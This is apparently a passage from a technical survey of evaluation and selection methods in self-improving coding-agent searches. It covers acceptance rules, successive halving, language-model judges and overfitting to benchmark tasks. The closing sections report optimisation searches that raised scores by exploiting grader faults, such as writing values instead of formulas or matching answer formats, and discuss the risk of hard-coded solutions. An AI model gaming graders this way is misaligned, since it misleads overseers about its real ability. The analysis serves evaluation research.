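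The winner's curse can also lead a search to pick the wrong agent, as SIFT's run on Terminal-Bench shows. The agent that scored highest on the 50 search tasks did no better than the starting agent on the full benchmark. Another agent solved 18 of the search tasks, one fewer than the top scorer, but averaged 36.7% over three full runs, nearly nine points more than the top scorer. A language model that compared the agents' code had ranked this other agent first. Its comparison identified that the top scorer's main new feature, a routine for checking its own work, was off by default. One search is little evidence of how reliable such judgments are, but a difference of one task in 50 was clearly no reason to prefer the top scorer.

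### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If too many changes are accepted by luck, the obvious remedy is to require more evidence. Researchers have tried several rules, all of which compare the candidate with the incumbent on the same tasks.

McNemar's test uses only the tasks that one agent solves and the other doesn't. If the candidate is no better than the other agent, it has at most an even chance of winning each of these tasks. The test calculates the probability of winning at least as many as the candidate did if each had an even chance, and accepts the candidate if that probability is below 5%. If the agents differ on 12 of 60 tasks, the candidate has to win at least ten of the 12, which gives it a lead of at least eight tasks, or 13 percentage points.

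PACE, ZayxShawn's rule, treats the disagreements as a series of bets. The candidate starts with a stake of 1. Each win multiplies the stake by 1.5, each loss halves it, and the search accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20. Eight straight wins are enough, since 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6, but a candidate with one loss needs ten wins. In a fair game, the chance of multiplying a stake by 20 is at most one in 20, however long the game lasts. The search can therefore check after every task and stop early without raising the false-acceptance rate above 5%.

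Both guarantees apply only to a single candidate chosen before anyone sees its results. If a search tests 80 worthless candidates this way, it may still accept four of them. If it picks the best of several candidates and then tests that one on the same tasks, the 5% limit no longer holds. Select-then-confirm addresses this by splitting the selection set in two. The search chooses a candidate on one half and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.

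A Bayes rule asks how good changes usually are. Let μ be the average true effect of a change, s the spread of true effects, and e the standard error of a measured gain. With independent errors, the rule that gives the highest expected improvement from a single decision is to accept a candidate whose measured gain exceeds

−μ × e² / s²

Suppose the average change lowers the score by two points and the spread is three points. If the two agents disagree on a fifth of tasks, a candidate should be accepted only if it gains more than 7.4 points on a 60-task test, or more than 2.2 on a 200-task test. If the average change is harmless, the threshold is zero and greedy acceptance is the best rule. Setting the threshold requires estimates of the mean μ and spread s, which Hu and Tang obtained from pilot runs that scored every candidate on a large separate set.

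Strict acceptance worked well in ZayxShawn's experiments, which planted one harmful instruction in the starting prompt so that removing it was a large, known improvement. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% brought no gain on a separate test. PACE made only the one real improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations. The benefit for final accuracy was less clear. With the 1.5B model, both rules gained 57 points. With the 3B model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy 54, but the greedy runs varied too much for five runs to establish a difference. When the planted instruction was less harmful, greedy gained 18 points and PACE 14.

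Hu and Tang compared the rules first on single decisions with fresh items and then over whole runs that reused 16 items. The first two columns give the average change in held-out accuracy per decision, in points. The last column compares each rule's final gain with that of greedy acceptance, averaged over the four settings of the main study.

| Rule | One decision, 16 items | One decision, 128 items | Whole run, compared with greedy |
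|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −0.47 | +0.50 | 0 |
| McNemar's test at 5% | +0.06 | +0.49 | −5.1 |
| PACE | +0.02 | +0.43 | — |
| Select-then-confirm | +0.06 | +0.55 | −1.6 |
| Bayes rule with pilot runs | +0.28 | +0.66 | −2.1 |

In Hu and Tang's tests of single decisions with 16 items, greedy acceptance did harm on average, and every other rule avoided this, mainly by accepting fewer changes. Over whole runs, none of the other rules they tried beat greedy acceptance. The deficits for select-then-confirm and the Bayes rule are small enough to be chance. The deficit for McNemar's test comes almost entirely from TREC, where it was 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger. McNemar's test accepted three changes in 16 runs there, while greedy acceptance accepted 41. Hu and Tang tested PACE as published only on single decisions. In their exploratory runs on TREC, a related betting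 rule accepted nothing with 16 items. With 64 items, it gained 16.0 points, compared with 17.8 for greedy acceptance, and its final score was barely inflated.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. The planted improvement in ZayxShawn's main experiment was worth more than 50 points, so it could pass any test. On TREC, the smaller models' loops made their gains in several moderate steps, and 16 items are too few to confirm a moderate step. A coding-agent search is usually like the TREC case. Suppose two agents get different results on a fifth of 60 tasks and the candidate is truly five points better. Greedy acceptance would keep it about 77% of the time, and McNemar's test about 14%. For a change that makes no difference, the figures are 44% and 3%. If useless changes are mostly harmless, accepting many of them does less harm than rejecting most real improvements. The stricter test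 makes more sense when changes often do damage, or when the search has enough tasks to detect real improvements reliably.

Searches like the Darwin Gödel Machine add almost every working agent to the archive, so lucky scores matter less at acceptance than when the search picks parents or the researchers pick a final agent. The search and the researchers could both use the ratio h² to shrink each score towards the archive average, shrinking scores from fewer tasks more. Suppose the archive averages 30%, true rates have a standard deviation of eight points, and errors are independent. A score of 50% on ten tasks then shrinks to about 35%, and a score of 43% on 200 tasks shrinks to about 41%, so the better-tested agent ranks first.

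Shrinking the scores requires no extra task runs. When Hu and Tang applied a version of this method to 151 finished loops with 16 items, it cut the average overstatement of the final gain from 10.8 points to 0.7. The average error for individual settings under greedy acceptance still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points, because comparing candidates with one another cannot reveal an error they all share.

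## Alternatives to fixed stages

A fixed stage commits the search to a batch of task runs before any results are in. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, complain that the search therefore keeps testing a new agent even after nine straight failures, while ignoring older agents that have had some success. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench search, an agent that can still edit code is tested on 60 tasks regardless of its results, so after nine failures it has 51 left. An agent with a true success rate of 40% would fail its first nine tasks only about 1% of the time, so the search already has good reason to test other agents. The complaint has less force on Polyglot, where a candidate stops after ten tasks unless it solves at least five.

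Wang and colleagues also object that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. When they reran the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation between an agent's score and the best score among its descendants was only 0.285 on SWE-bench and 0.383 on Polyglot. Noise must explain part of this weak correlation, since a score on 60 tasks or fewer is a rough measure even of the agent itself. Testing each agent on more tasks would reduce the noise, but it wouldn't solve the problem if the agents that code well are partly different from those that produce good descendants.

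### Successive halving

Statisticians have long studied a gambler who must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown odds. In an agent search, the candidates are the machines and the task runs are the plays. One simple strategy is successive halving, which tests all candidates a little, drops the worse half, and repeats with more tests each until one remains. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) traces it to a 2013 paper by Karnin and colleagues. With 32 candidates, it could go like this:

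| Round | Candidates | Total tasks each | New task runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 10 | 320 |
| 2 | 16 | 20 | 160 |
| 3 | 8 | 40 | 160 |
| 4 | 4 | 80 | 160 |
| 5 | 2 | 160 | 160 |

The total is 960 task runs if candidates keep their earlier results and attempt only new tasks. Testing all 32 candidates on 160 tasks would take 5,120 runs.

Successive halving advances the top-ranked half of the candidates instead of setting a pass mark, so the standard rises as candidates improve. But half the pool advances even when every candidate is bad.

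The first cut is the riskiest. Suppose one candidate has a true success rate of 50%, the other 31 have 40%, and each is tested on a separate set of ten tasks. The better candidate finishes in the top half only about 73% of the time. But if half the pool is broken, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, the first cut removes the broken agents and the better candidate almost certainly survives.

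The bigger difficulty is that successive halving needs all its candidates at the start. A self-improving search doesn't have them, because it uses scores to decide which agent to modify next. It could write 32 candidates from one parent, halve them down to a winner and repeat from there, but each generation would take 960 task runs. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's prices, $22,000 would buy about 3,770 runs, which is not enough for four generations. Successive halving is better suited to picking one agent from the pool after the search ends.

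Fixed stages also waste time. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that no candidate can advance until every test in the round has finished, so processors sit idle while the slowest test runs. Coding tasks make this worse because they vary so much in length. Wang and colleagues let an agent work on a single task for up to an hour.

*A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (2018) introduced asynchronous successive halving, which promotes candidates without waiting for every candidate to finish a stage. When a processor becomes free, the search promotes a candidate that currently ranks in the top half at its level. If there is none, it starts a new candidate on the smallest test. For example, once two candidates have taken ten tasks, the better one can move on to 20. The search doesn't need to know the number of candidates beforehand, so it can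 add agents as it writes them.

The drawback is that some candidates advance only because they finished early, as *Optimizing Hyperparameters with Conformal Quantile Regression* (2023) notes. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), this usually does little harm, because rankings tend to stay much the same from one level to the next. That is a reasonable expectation when tuning the settings of an ordinary machine-learning model, but less so when testing coding agents on ten tasks, where an agent with a true success rate of 45% outscores one with a rate of 40% only half the time.

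Hyperband addresses a different problem, which is that nobody knows how large the first test should be. It repeats successive halving with different starting sizes. With 960 task runs for each repetition, the first could start 32 candidates on ten tasks, the second could start 12 on 40 tasks, and the third could test six on all 160 tasks straight away. If ten tasks are too few, the other two repetitions still start with larger tests, but all three together use three times as many task runs as one.

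In racing, all candidates attempt the same tasks in the same order, without rounds, and a candidate drops out as soon as a statistical test shows that it is worse than the leader. This removes broken agents quickly. If the leader has solved five tasks and a broken agent none, the chance of a result this one-sided between equal agents is one in 32. A leader that solves half its tasks reaches five after about ten, though a search that checks after every task needs a stricter threshold than 5% and so would take a few more. Telling apart agents whose scores differ by five percentage points can take over 600 shared tasks, so a race over 60 tasks would remove the broken agents and keep nearly all the others.

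### One task at a time

Wang and colleagues' own search, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, chooses at each step whether to write a new agent or run an existing one on one more task.

The search writes a new agent whenever its archive holds no more than N^0.6 agents, where N is the number of task runs so far. Otherwise, it tests an existing agent. This gives about 16 agents after 100 task runs, 56 after 800 and 220 after 8,000. The average number of tests per agent rises from 6 to 14 to 36, so the search explores widely at first and tests each agent more thoroughly later.

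To choose which agent to test, it uses Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. For an agent with s solved tasks and f failed ones, the distribution

Beta(τ(1 + s), τ(1 + f))

describes how plausible each possible true rate is. The search draws one random number from each agent's distribution, and the agent with the highest number gets the next task. Take τ = 1 and an agent that has solved six of its ten tasks. An agent with nine straight failures draws a higher number than this one about 0.3% of the time, so it gets almost no further tests. An agent with no tests at all draws a higher number 42% of the time. The search therefore gives newcomers a fair chance without having to give each of them a full batch.

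The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it starts at 1 and reaches 10 when a tenth of the budget remains. As τ grows, each agent's draws stay closer to its average, and the untested agent's chance of beating the other falls from 42% to about 24%.

The search chooses which agent to modify in the same way, except that it pools the results of an agent and all its descendants. Wang and colleagues call such a family a clade. Suppose an agent solved four of ten tasks, and its two children solved 12 of 20 and 9 of 15. The pooled record is 25 out of 45, or 56%, so the search treats the parent as promising. The Darwin Gödel Machine would give the same parent a weight of 0.09. The parent's own 40% score gives 0.27, and having two working children divides that by three, however well the children did.

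Pooling an agent's test results with those of its descendants bases each choice on more data, which reduces noise. It also gives more weight to the family's best members, since they get the most tests. A new agent has no descendants, so the search at first evaluates it only on its own results.

When the budget runs out, the search selects a final agent by comparing a low percentile of each agent's distribution, a success rate that the agent's true rate very probably exceeds. This makes the search less likely to select an agent that got lucky on a few tasks. Wang and colleagues give this setting as 1, presumably the first percentile. At that percentile, an agent that solved six of ten tasks is rated at 26% and one that solved 50 of 100 at 39%, so the search selects the second.

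Wang and colleagues compared the method with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with Robeyns and colleagues' search, allowing each 800 task runs. The two older searches use an agent's own score to guide the choice of parents, while the new one uses the pooled record. The correlations measure how well each guide matched the best score among an agent's descendants. The weighted version gives more weight to agents whose predictions are based on more test results.

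| | Robeyns and colleagues | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench: weighted correlation | 0.444 | 0.285 | 0.778 |
| SWE-bench: unweighted correlation | 0.444 | 0.406 | 0.512 |
| SWE-bench: final score (start 40.0%) | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| SWE-bench: CPU-hours | stuck after 360 task runs | 1,231 | 517 |
| Polyglot: weighted correlation | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.626 |
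| Polyglot: unweighted correlation | 0.274 | 0.357 | 0.873 |
| Polyglot: final score (start 20.3%) | 25.4% | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| Polyglot: CPU-hours | 572 | 2,385 | 347 |

To avoid circularity, Wang and colleagues removed the agent's own tests from the pooled record, along with the branch that contained its best descendant. The pooled record still has the higher correlation in all four comparisons. The size of its lead is uncertain, because its lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench shrinks from 0.49 to 0.11 when every agent counts equally. Each correlation also comes from a different set of agents, the ones that search produced.

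The final scores are much weaker evidence, because gaps of two tasks could easily be due to chance. On SWE-bench, the three agents solved 34, 32 and 30 of the same 60 tasks. The Polyglot scores match 18, 16 and 15 solved out of 59, which is the number of different tasks in the Darwin Gödel Machine's two search lists. The highest of those scores, 30.5%, doesn't match any whole number of tasks out of the full 225.

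The Huxley-Gödel Machine's saving in CPU-hours is too large to be chance, but it probably has little to do with choosing tests well, because the Darwin Gödel Machine did the same number of task runs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine writes and tests agents in parallel, starting a new job whenever a processor is free. This should reduce the time reserved processors spend waiting, which is included in "allocated" CPU-hours.

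Running tests in parallel also creates a bias, because easy tasks usually finish sooner than hard ones and so are overrepresented in an agent's first results. Wang and colleagues saw many agents succeed on their first ten tasks and then fall back quickly, and the effect took 50 tasks to nearly disappear. In an 800-run search, the average agent gets far fewer than 50 tests. The low percentile partly protects the final choice, but nothing similar protects the choice of which agent to test or modify. Counting results in the order the runs started would avoid the problem but require some waiting.

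A longer search gives better evidence that the method finds improvements. Over 8,000 task runs on all of SWE-bench Verified, the agent's score with GPT-5 mini rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, it rose from 34.8% to 40.1%.

The success of a search depends on the quality of the edits as well as on how tests are allocated. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept these sampling rules and mainly changed the evidence that an agent sees before editing itself. Instead of one failed attempt, the agent may see its attempts at two different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task. With 200 task runs and 24 new agents each, the original method raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 77.9%, and the modified one raised it to 93.2%. On SWE-bench the scores were 73.3% and 78.3%, a difference of three tasks. At least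 on Polyglot, better edits made far more difference than any of the allocation methods in the table above.

### Light tests during the search, heavy tests at the end

A search uses scores to choose what to try next and, at the end, which agent to return. Luo and colleagues argue that rough scores are good enough for the first choice but not for the second. Their method, EvalAlloc, divides the budget accordingly.

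As in the replays described earlier, the search tests each of the first ten candidates on all 300 search items and each later one on 60. Fifty-four of those 60 items are the same for every later candidate, and the other six can change as new results come in. With 80 candidates, the search takes 10 × 300 + 70 × 60 = 7,200 tests, or 30% of the 24,000 needed to test every candidate on all 300 items.

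After the search, successive halving picks the winner from the finished pool. It keeps 30 candidates after the first 30 items, 15 after 60 and eight after 120, then tests those eight on all 300, so the final choice is always based on actual results for the whole set. The program reuses results from the search and runs only the missing tests.

Luo and colleagues tested this in two published systems that evolve programs with language models, ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve. Their version of fixed stages tested each candidate on 20% of the items, and those that met a top-quarter threshold went on to the full set. The scores below are averages over four benchmarks, measured on items the searches never used. The amount of testing is given as a share of what it would take to test every proposed program on all 300 items, with programs that crash counted as zero.

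| Testing method | ShinkaEvolve: score | Cost | AdaEvolve: score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; keep the last working program | 50.4% | 0% | 59.1% | 0% |
| Successive halving at the end only | 67.8% | 22% | 64.0% | 23% |
| Random half of the items | 69.1% | 42% | 68.9% | 49% |
| Fixed stages | 69.5% | 47% | 70.1% | 56% |
| All items | 69.7% | 84% | 70.9% | 99% |
| EvalAlloc | 70.8% | 44% | 72.3% | 46% |

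EvalAlloc matches full testing at about half the cost. It scores one to two points higher than fixed stages, at a slightly lower cost. That lead could easily be chance, because each setting had three runs and standard deviations were as high as 11 points on one benchmark.

In the second row, a search run without scores still produced good programs, and successive halving found some of them, raising the ShinkaEvolve result by 17 points. When Luo and colleagues removed the final selection from EvalAlloc, the score fell by less than two points and the cost fell to 27%. Final testing therefore matters most when the scores from the search are poor or missing.

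In ShinkaEvolve, EvalAlloc used 52% as many tests as full testing but 65% as many tokens, so counting tests somewhat overstates how much computation it saves. Better harnesses tended to use more tokens per item, and EvalAlloc gives them most of the late tests. Coding agents may show the same pattern, although none of these benchmarks involves coding.

### Asking a language model whom to test

A language model can compare two agents' code for a few cents. In SIFT, a judge model compares each candidate that passes the four-task check with up to ten leading agents, one at a time. It picks the better agent in each pair based on their complete source files, without access to tasks or test results. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, while a 50-task test costs $6.00.

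Fu and colleagues turn these opinions into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use for sports teams. Each agent i has a strength θ_i, and the model assumes that the judge prefers i to j with probability

θ_i / (θ_i + θ_j)

The program estimates each agent's strength by finding the values that best fit all the wins and losses so far, assuming that an agent twice as strong as another wins two comparisons out of three. It then keeps only the resulting order. Candidates wait for their 50-task test in a queue sorted by the sum of their judge rank and score rank. An agent's chance of becoming a parent depends on the same two ranks and falls each time the search picks it.

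The table gives scores on the full Polyglot benchmark:

| Coding model | Search | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | None (starting agent) | – | 14.2% |
| o3-mini | Darwin Gödel Machine | – | 30.7% |
| o3-mini | SIFT | None | 29.8% |
| o3-mini | SIFT | GPT-5-mini | 31.6% |
| o3-mini | SIFT | GPT-5.4 | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | None (starting agent) | – | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | SIFT | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 31.1% |
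| Qwen3-Coder-30B | SIFT | GPT-5.4 | 32.0% |

Three more o3-mini runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%, so the strong judge probably helps, although there is only one run without a judge to compare them with. Fu and colleagues also report beating the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 30.5%, but that comparison means little because the 30.5% appears to cover 59 tasks and SIFT's scores cover 225.

The saving is clearer than the gain in score. The first Qwen search cost $34 and took 224 CPU-hours, while Wang and colleagues needed 2,385 CPU-hours for the Darwin Gödel Machine with the same coding model. The o3-mini search with the GPT-5.4 judge was also cheap, though Fu and colleagues give two accounts of it that don't match: 30 modifications, 42 CPU-hours and $150 in one, and 20 modifications, 59 CPU-hours and $87 in the other.

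The judge's ranking agreed fairly well with measured scores. Across 50 agents from the first Qwen search, the rank correlation was 0.68 when the judge read whole files and 0.40 when it read lists of changes. On Terminal-Bench, it was 0.72 with GPT-5.4 and 0.71 with the weaker GPT-5. Among the five agents each judge ranked highest, however, GPT-5.4 ordered every pair correctly, while GPT-5 ordered only half of them correctly, no better than guessing.

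Zeng and colleagues found that model judges could not reliably tell helpful written skills from harmful ones. As the pool of candidates grew, the best skill in it improved, but the one each selection method picked stayed about as good as a random choice.

The disagreement most likely arose because the judges compared different things. SIFT's judge reads programs, some of which contain faults that a careful reader can spot, such as a new feature that is off by default. Zeng and colleagues' judges read records of attempts at tasks, so luck in the attempts added to the judges' own errors. The skills may also have been closer in quality than SIFT's agents. GPT-5's results suggest that such closeness matters, since the model could sort good agents from bad but couldn't rank the best ones.

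*JET* (2026) describes a search for agent programs in which the judge's marking criteria change during the search. In one set of searches, a judge with fixed criteria failed to pick the best available program in an average of 17 of 40 rounds, while the evolving judge always picked the best. But even a perfect final choice among the programs from the fixed-criteria searches would have closed only about 10% of the gap in final results between the two kinds of search. The rest came from the better programs that the evolving judge's guidance produced.

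A judge's opinion is still no substitute for a final test. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about SIFT in particular and illustrates the danger of asking a judge repeatedly. If a judge wrongly accepts a bad candidate one time in four, there is a 58% probability that it will do so at least once in three independent judgments.

### Searching without task scores

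Two recent searches run no benchmark tasks until the search is over. In *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), an agent learns from earlier attempts at self-modification by reading records of the previous generation's reasoning, commands, code changes and failed checks. It then edits its own code. For example, an agent that had trouble reading a long log might write itself a better log reader. Two lineages, one focused on missing abilities and the other on recovering from mistakes, do this in parallel for ten generations and share their records.

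Yang and colleagues compared the two final SelfSearch agents with agents from two searches that scored each revision on ten SWE-bench tasks. The linear search always revised the latest agent, while the archive search could also revise earlier ones. On 110 other SWE-bench Verified tasks with DeepSeek models, both SelfSearch agents solved 87.3%, the archive-search agent solved 86.4%, and the linear-search agent and the starting agent each solved 81.8%. With OpenAI's models, the SelfSearch agents solved 78.2% and 75.5%, the linear-search agent solved 77.3%, and the archive-search agent and the starting agent each solved 76.4%. SelfSearch cost $4.03 with DeepSeek and $6.52 with OpenAI, less than either alternative with either provider's models.

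Most of these differences amount to a task or two. The comparison also favors SelfSearch, because a ten-task score has a standard error of about 12 points for agents this good, so the other searches were choosing nearly at random. The comparison is a good reason not to use ten-task scores to rank working agents, but it is much weaker evidence about searches that test on 60 or 200 tasks.

In each generation, Ren and colleagues' search, ELITE, produces seven different modifications of the same parent. A model then reads all seven, identifies which changes are compatible, and writes one new agent that combines those changes. The new agent replaces the parent only if it loads properly and passes simple checks of its tool calls and main loop.

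All the searches started from the same agent. The table gives scores on the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks that the other two used for selection. The DeepSeek scores are averages of three runs.

| | Task runs during search | Hours (DeepSeek) | Cost (DeepSeek) | Score with DeepSeek | Score with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | – | – | 60.0% | 33.3% |
| ELITE | 0 | 4.9 | $8 | 85.6% | 45.6% |
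| Darwin Gödel Machine | about 810 | 43.2 | $45 | 86.7% | 50.0% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 800 | 15.7 | $30 | 88.3% | 48.3% |

ELITE comes within three points of the other two searches with DeepSeek and within five with Qwen, even though the tasks favour them. This is partly because the starting agent was easy to improve. In one DeepSeek run that Ren and colleagues examined afterwards, six of the seven modifications in the first successful generation scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, so almost any choice would have captured most of the gain. The combined agent scored 81.7%. The remaining generations added five points, with two setbacks that the search could not detect.

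Ren and colleagues also tried mini-swe-agent, an established open-source agent, with Claude Opus 5.5. Six accepted changes raised its score from 71.7% to 83.3%, or seven more tasks out of 60, so a crude starting agent doesn't fully explain the gains.

In another variant, they tested the seven modifications on 30 tasks in each generation and kept the top scorer. The final agent reached 91.7%, but this was a single run, and the agent may have partly overfit to those tasks. The final score was 83.3% when a model picked one modification and 85.0% when SIFT's method was used to pick one. Without the simple checks, the score averaged 59.4%, no better than the starting agent's. A search can apparently do without scores while improvements are large and obvious, but it still has to catch broken agents.

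### When each method suits

| Method | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed stages | Searches where many candidates are broken and simple bookkeeping matters | Hopeless and promising agents take equally large batches |
| Successive halving | Choosing one agent from a finished pool | The first cut is noisy, and every round waits for its slowest test |
| Asynchronous halving | Many processors, with candidates arriving one by one | Small tests lead to many wrong promotions |
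| Hyperband | Pools where nobody knows how large the first test should be | Costs as much as several runs of successive halving |
| Racing | Removing candidates that are far behind the leader | Rarely separates close competitors |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Long searches in which families of agents build up a record | Most agents get few tests, on different tasks |
| EvalAlloc | Long searches over a fixed set of items that must return one agent | The first ten candidates take the full set, and nobody has yet shown that it works on coding tasks |
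| SIFT | Expensive tests, visible differences in code and a strong judge | The judge may be guessing when candidates are close |
| No task scores | Starting agents with obvious faults, or work that has no good test set | The search cannot tell when a working agent gets worse |

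## Overfitting the search to its own tasks

A search can overfit by producing agents that are better at the tasks it scores them on than at programming in general. Like luck, overfitting raises the winner's score, but it has different causes and needs different remedies.

### Telling overfitting from luck

Rerunning an agent on the same tasks removes its luck in the attempts but not its adaptation to those tasks, which shows only on new ones. Inflation therefore has two parts:

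inflation = (recorded score − rerun score) + (rerun score − held-out score)

Suppose an agent scored 50% during the search, averages 45% over several reruns on the same tasks, and gets 38% on held-out tasks. Five points of the 12-point drop are due to luck, and seven are due to the change of tasks. The held-out tasks may be harder, and running the starting agent on both sets would check for this. If it scores three points lower on the held-out tasks, only about four of the seven points are due to overfitting.

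In the Terminal-Bench searches that Zeng and colleagues reran, the recorded gains disappeared on the same tasks, so they were due to luck rather than overfitting, which requires a change that actually helps on the selection set.

Held-out tasks from the same benchmark can still fail to detect overfitting to the grader, because they usually share a grading program with the selection set. An agent that exploits a fault in that program scores well on both sets.

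| Source of the extra score | Same tasks again | New tasks, same benchmark | Another benchmark, or a repaired grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky attempts | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears |
| Fit to particular tasks | Stays | Disappears | Disappears |
| Fit to the grader or task format | Stays | Stays | Disappears |

### How an agent adapts to its tasks

Repeatedly selecting candidates on the same set of tasks is enough to cause overfitting, even if the model that proposes changes has no information about the tasks. Some changes happen to suit those tasks, and the search keeps building on these changes.

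Adaptation can go much faster when the proposer reads logs of failed tasks, because a log shows what went wrong and in which project. The Darwin Gödel Machine also gives its diagnosing model SWE-bench's private tests, which the coding agent never sees during a task. Details of these tests could still reach the agent, because the diagnosing model's suggestion becomes a change to the agent, and the changed agent then attempts the same set of tasks.

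Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that hard-coding solutions would be an easy way to score well. They say they inspected the logs and modifications by hand and found no sign of memorized solutions or code aimed at particular tests. The prompt also asks for general improvements, and they point out that the resulting changes often helped on other tasks and with other models.

Someone inspecting the agent should notice a hard-coded answer, which would look out of place in a general-purpose agent. They are less likely to notice a reasonable-looking tool that suits Django, the source of 153 of the 200 tasks. Showing the diagnosing model only whether the agent passed would remove the direct leak, but the model's suggestions would probably be vaguer.

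### Why reusing a test set breaks its guarantee

The usual guarantees for a test score assume that nobody used the test results to design the agent. If k agents are fixed in advance and each takes n random tasks, then with 95% probability every score is within

√(ln(40k) / 2n)

of that agent's true rate. For 80 agents and 200 tasks, this margin is 14 points. For 8,000 agents it is only 18, so testing many agents does little damage as long as the results don't influence which agents come next.

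In a self-improving search, later candidates depend on earlier scores, which can inflate their own scores. Suppose someone who knows none of the answers to 60 true-or-false questions submits 60 random answer sheets and learns each sheet's score. The best sheet gets about 65%. The guesser then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below half and takes a majority vote on each question. The combined sheet scores about 79%, although the guesser would still get only 50% on new questions. Its score is 29 points too high, which is more than the 25-point margin the formula gives for 61 sheets fixed in advance.

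The quiz is a worst case, because a harness change can't flip the results of individual tasks so freely. But a proposer that merges high-scoring changes does something similar.

The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015, makes it safer to reuse a test set by keeping a second set of tasks behind a filter. For each new agent, the filter compares the scores on the open and hidden sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the open score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden tasks. If they differ too much, it returns the hidden score with some random noise added. Each noisy score uses up part of a fixed budget, and the guarantee against overfitting lasts only until that budget runs out.

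Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder for competition leaderboards in the same year. It gives a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best score. The quiz guesser would learn very little from it, because most random answer sheets would get the same reply.

Neither guarantee is much use with so few tasks. For k candidates and n tasks, the Ladder's error bound is proportional to the cube root of ln(kn)/n. With 80 candidates and 500 tasks, that is 0.28, or 28 percentage points before any constant factor. A search can still apply the principle by giving the proposer fewer and coarser results from the tasks used to select candidates.

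### A search that fitted six models

An appendix to Aggarwal and colleagues' study of computer-use agents contains an unusually clear example of overfitting. They asked a coding agent to find a better way of estimating a model's benchmark score from a few tasks. The agent had the results of six models on 107 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, and it could change both the rule for choosing 32 of those tasks and the formula for predicting the full score from them.

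A program tested each method by fitting it to five of the six models and predicting the sixth, leaving out each model in turn. The coding agent saw the average error and revised its method. Over 34 methods, this validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01.

Aggarwal and colleagues had held out a seventh model, whose results the coding agent never saw. The error on that model went from 3.90 points at the start to 4.00 at the end. The search had found methods that fitted the other six models almost perfectly but did not reduce the error on a new one.

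Every method used the same stored results, so random variation between task runs could not have produced the improvement. Leaving one model out each time didn't prevent overfitting, because the coding agent used the error on the left-out models to choose its next method. The experiment had only one search and one withheld model, so it can't show how often such overfitting happens. But the validation error of 0.01 points was already a reason to suspect overfitting, since no method is likely to predict new models that accurately from 32 tasks.

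### Gains that came from faults in the grader

Zeng and colleagues audited the largest gains reported for searches that rewrite an agent's instructions, covering twelve benchmarks and three models. An AI agent flagged instructions produced by the searches that might explain the gain. The researchers checked these by hand, wrote the most likely explanation as a single rule, and added only that rule to the starting prompt.

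There were 27 pairs of model and benchmark with a reported gain above three points. The single rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain. Most of the rules took advantage of how the benchmark graded answers. The table gives the gains for one of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna, in points:

| Benchmark | Fault | Gain from search | Gain from one rule | Search gain after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | The grader reads every formula as an empty cell | 38.4 | 39.9 | 5.9 |
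| AIME 2025 | The grader accepts only a bare whole number | 39.5 | 57.8 | 2.5 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | One answer option is correct whenever it appears | 36.8 | 9.7 | −1.2 |
| OfficeQA | The released version drops an instruction on answer format | 21.1 | 21.4 | −0.1 |
| DocVQA | The answer must match the reference almost exactly | 14.1 | 15.5 | −0.7 |
| HotpotQA | Correct answers in other words count as wrong | 6.7 | 12.6 | 5.5 |

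Across all the repaired benchmarks and models, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. On AIME, a mathematics competition, repairing the grader raised the starting agent's score from 11.5% to 80.3%. The agent could already solve most of the problems but wrote the answers in a form the grader couldn't parse.

In 85 of LiveMathematicianBench's 177 questions, one option states that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. Whenever this option appears, it is the right answer. The models didn't choose it consistently when given only a one-sentence rule. The instructions from the search gave a reason for choosing it, listed its possible wordings and repeated the advice just before the final answer. With these instructions, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the option on 92% of the questions where it was correct, compared with 27% with the one-sentence rule.

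The 38.4-point gain on SpreadsheetBench was measured on test tasks that the searches had not used, so an ordinary held-out test would have confirmed it.

Noisy selection favours faults like these because they affect many tasks at once. Under the original spreadsheet grader, writing values instead of formulas raised scores by about 30 points, and all eight runs of one method with GPT-5.4 nano found this shortcut. Under the repaired grader, it still added about six points, because the repair used spreadsheet software that lacks some functions. Six points is two or three tasks on the 39-task selection set, and only two of 12 new searches produced instructions that kept the shortcut.

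Some gains were real. On HotpotQA, the agents got better at finding relevant articles and kept 5 to 8 points of improvement after the repair. On HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark in which Zeng and colleagues found no fault, better search strategies raised scores by 8 to 13 points. The researchers also can't conclude from the audit that the other instructions were worthless, because they wrote each rule after seeing what the search had found.

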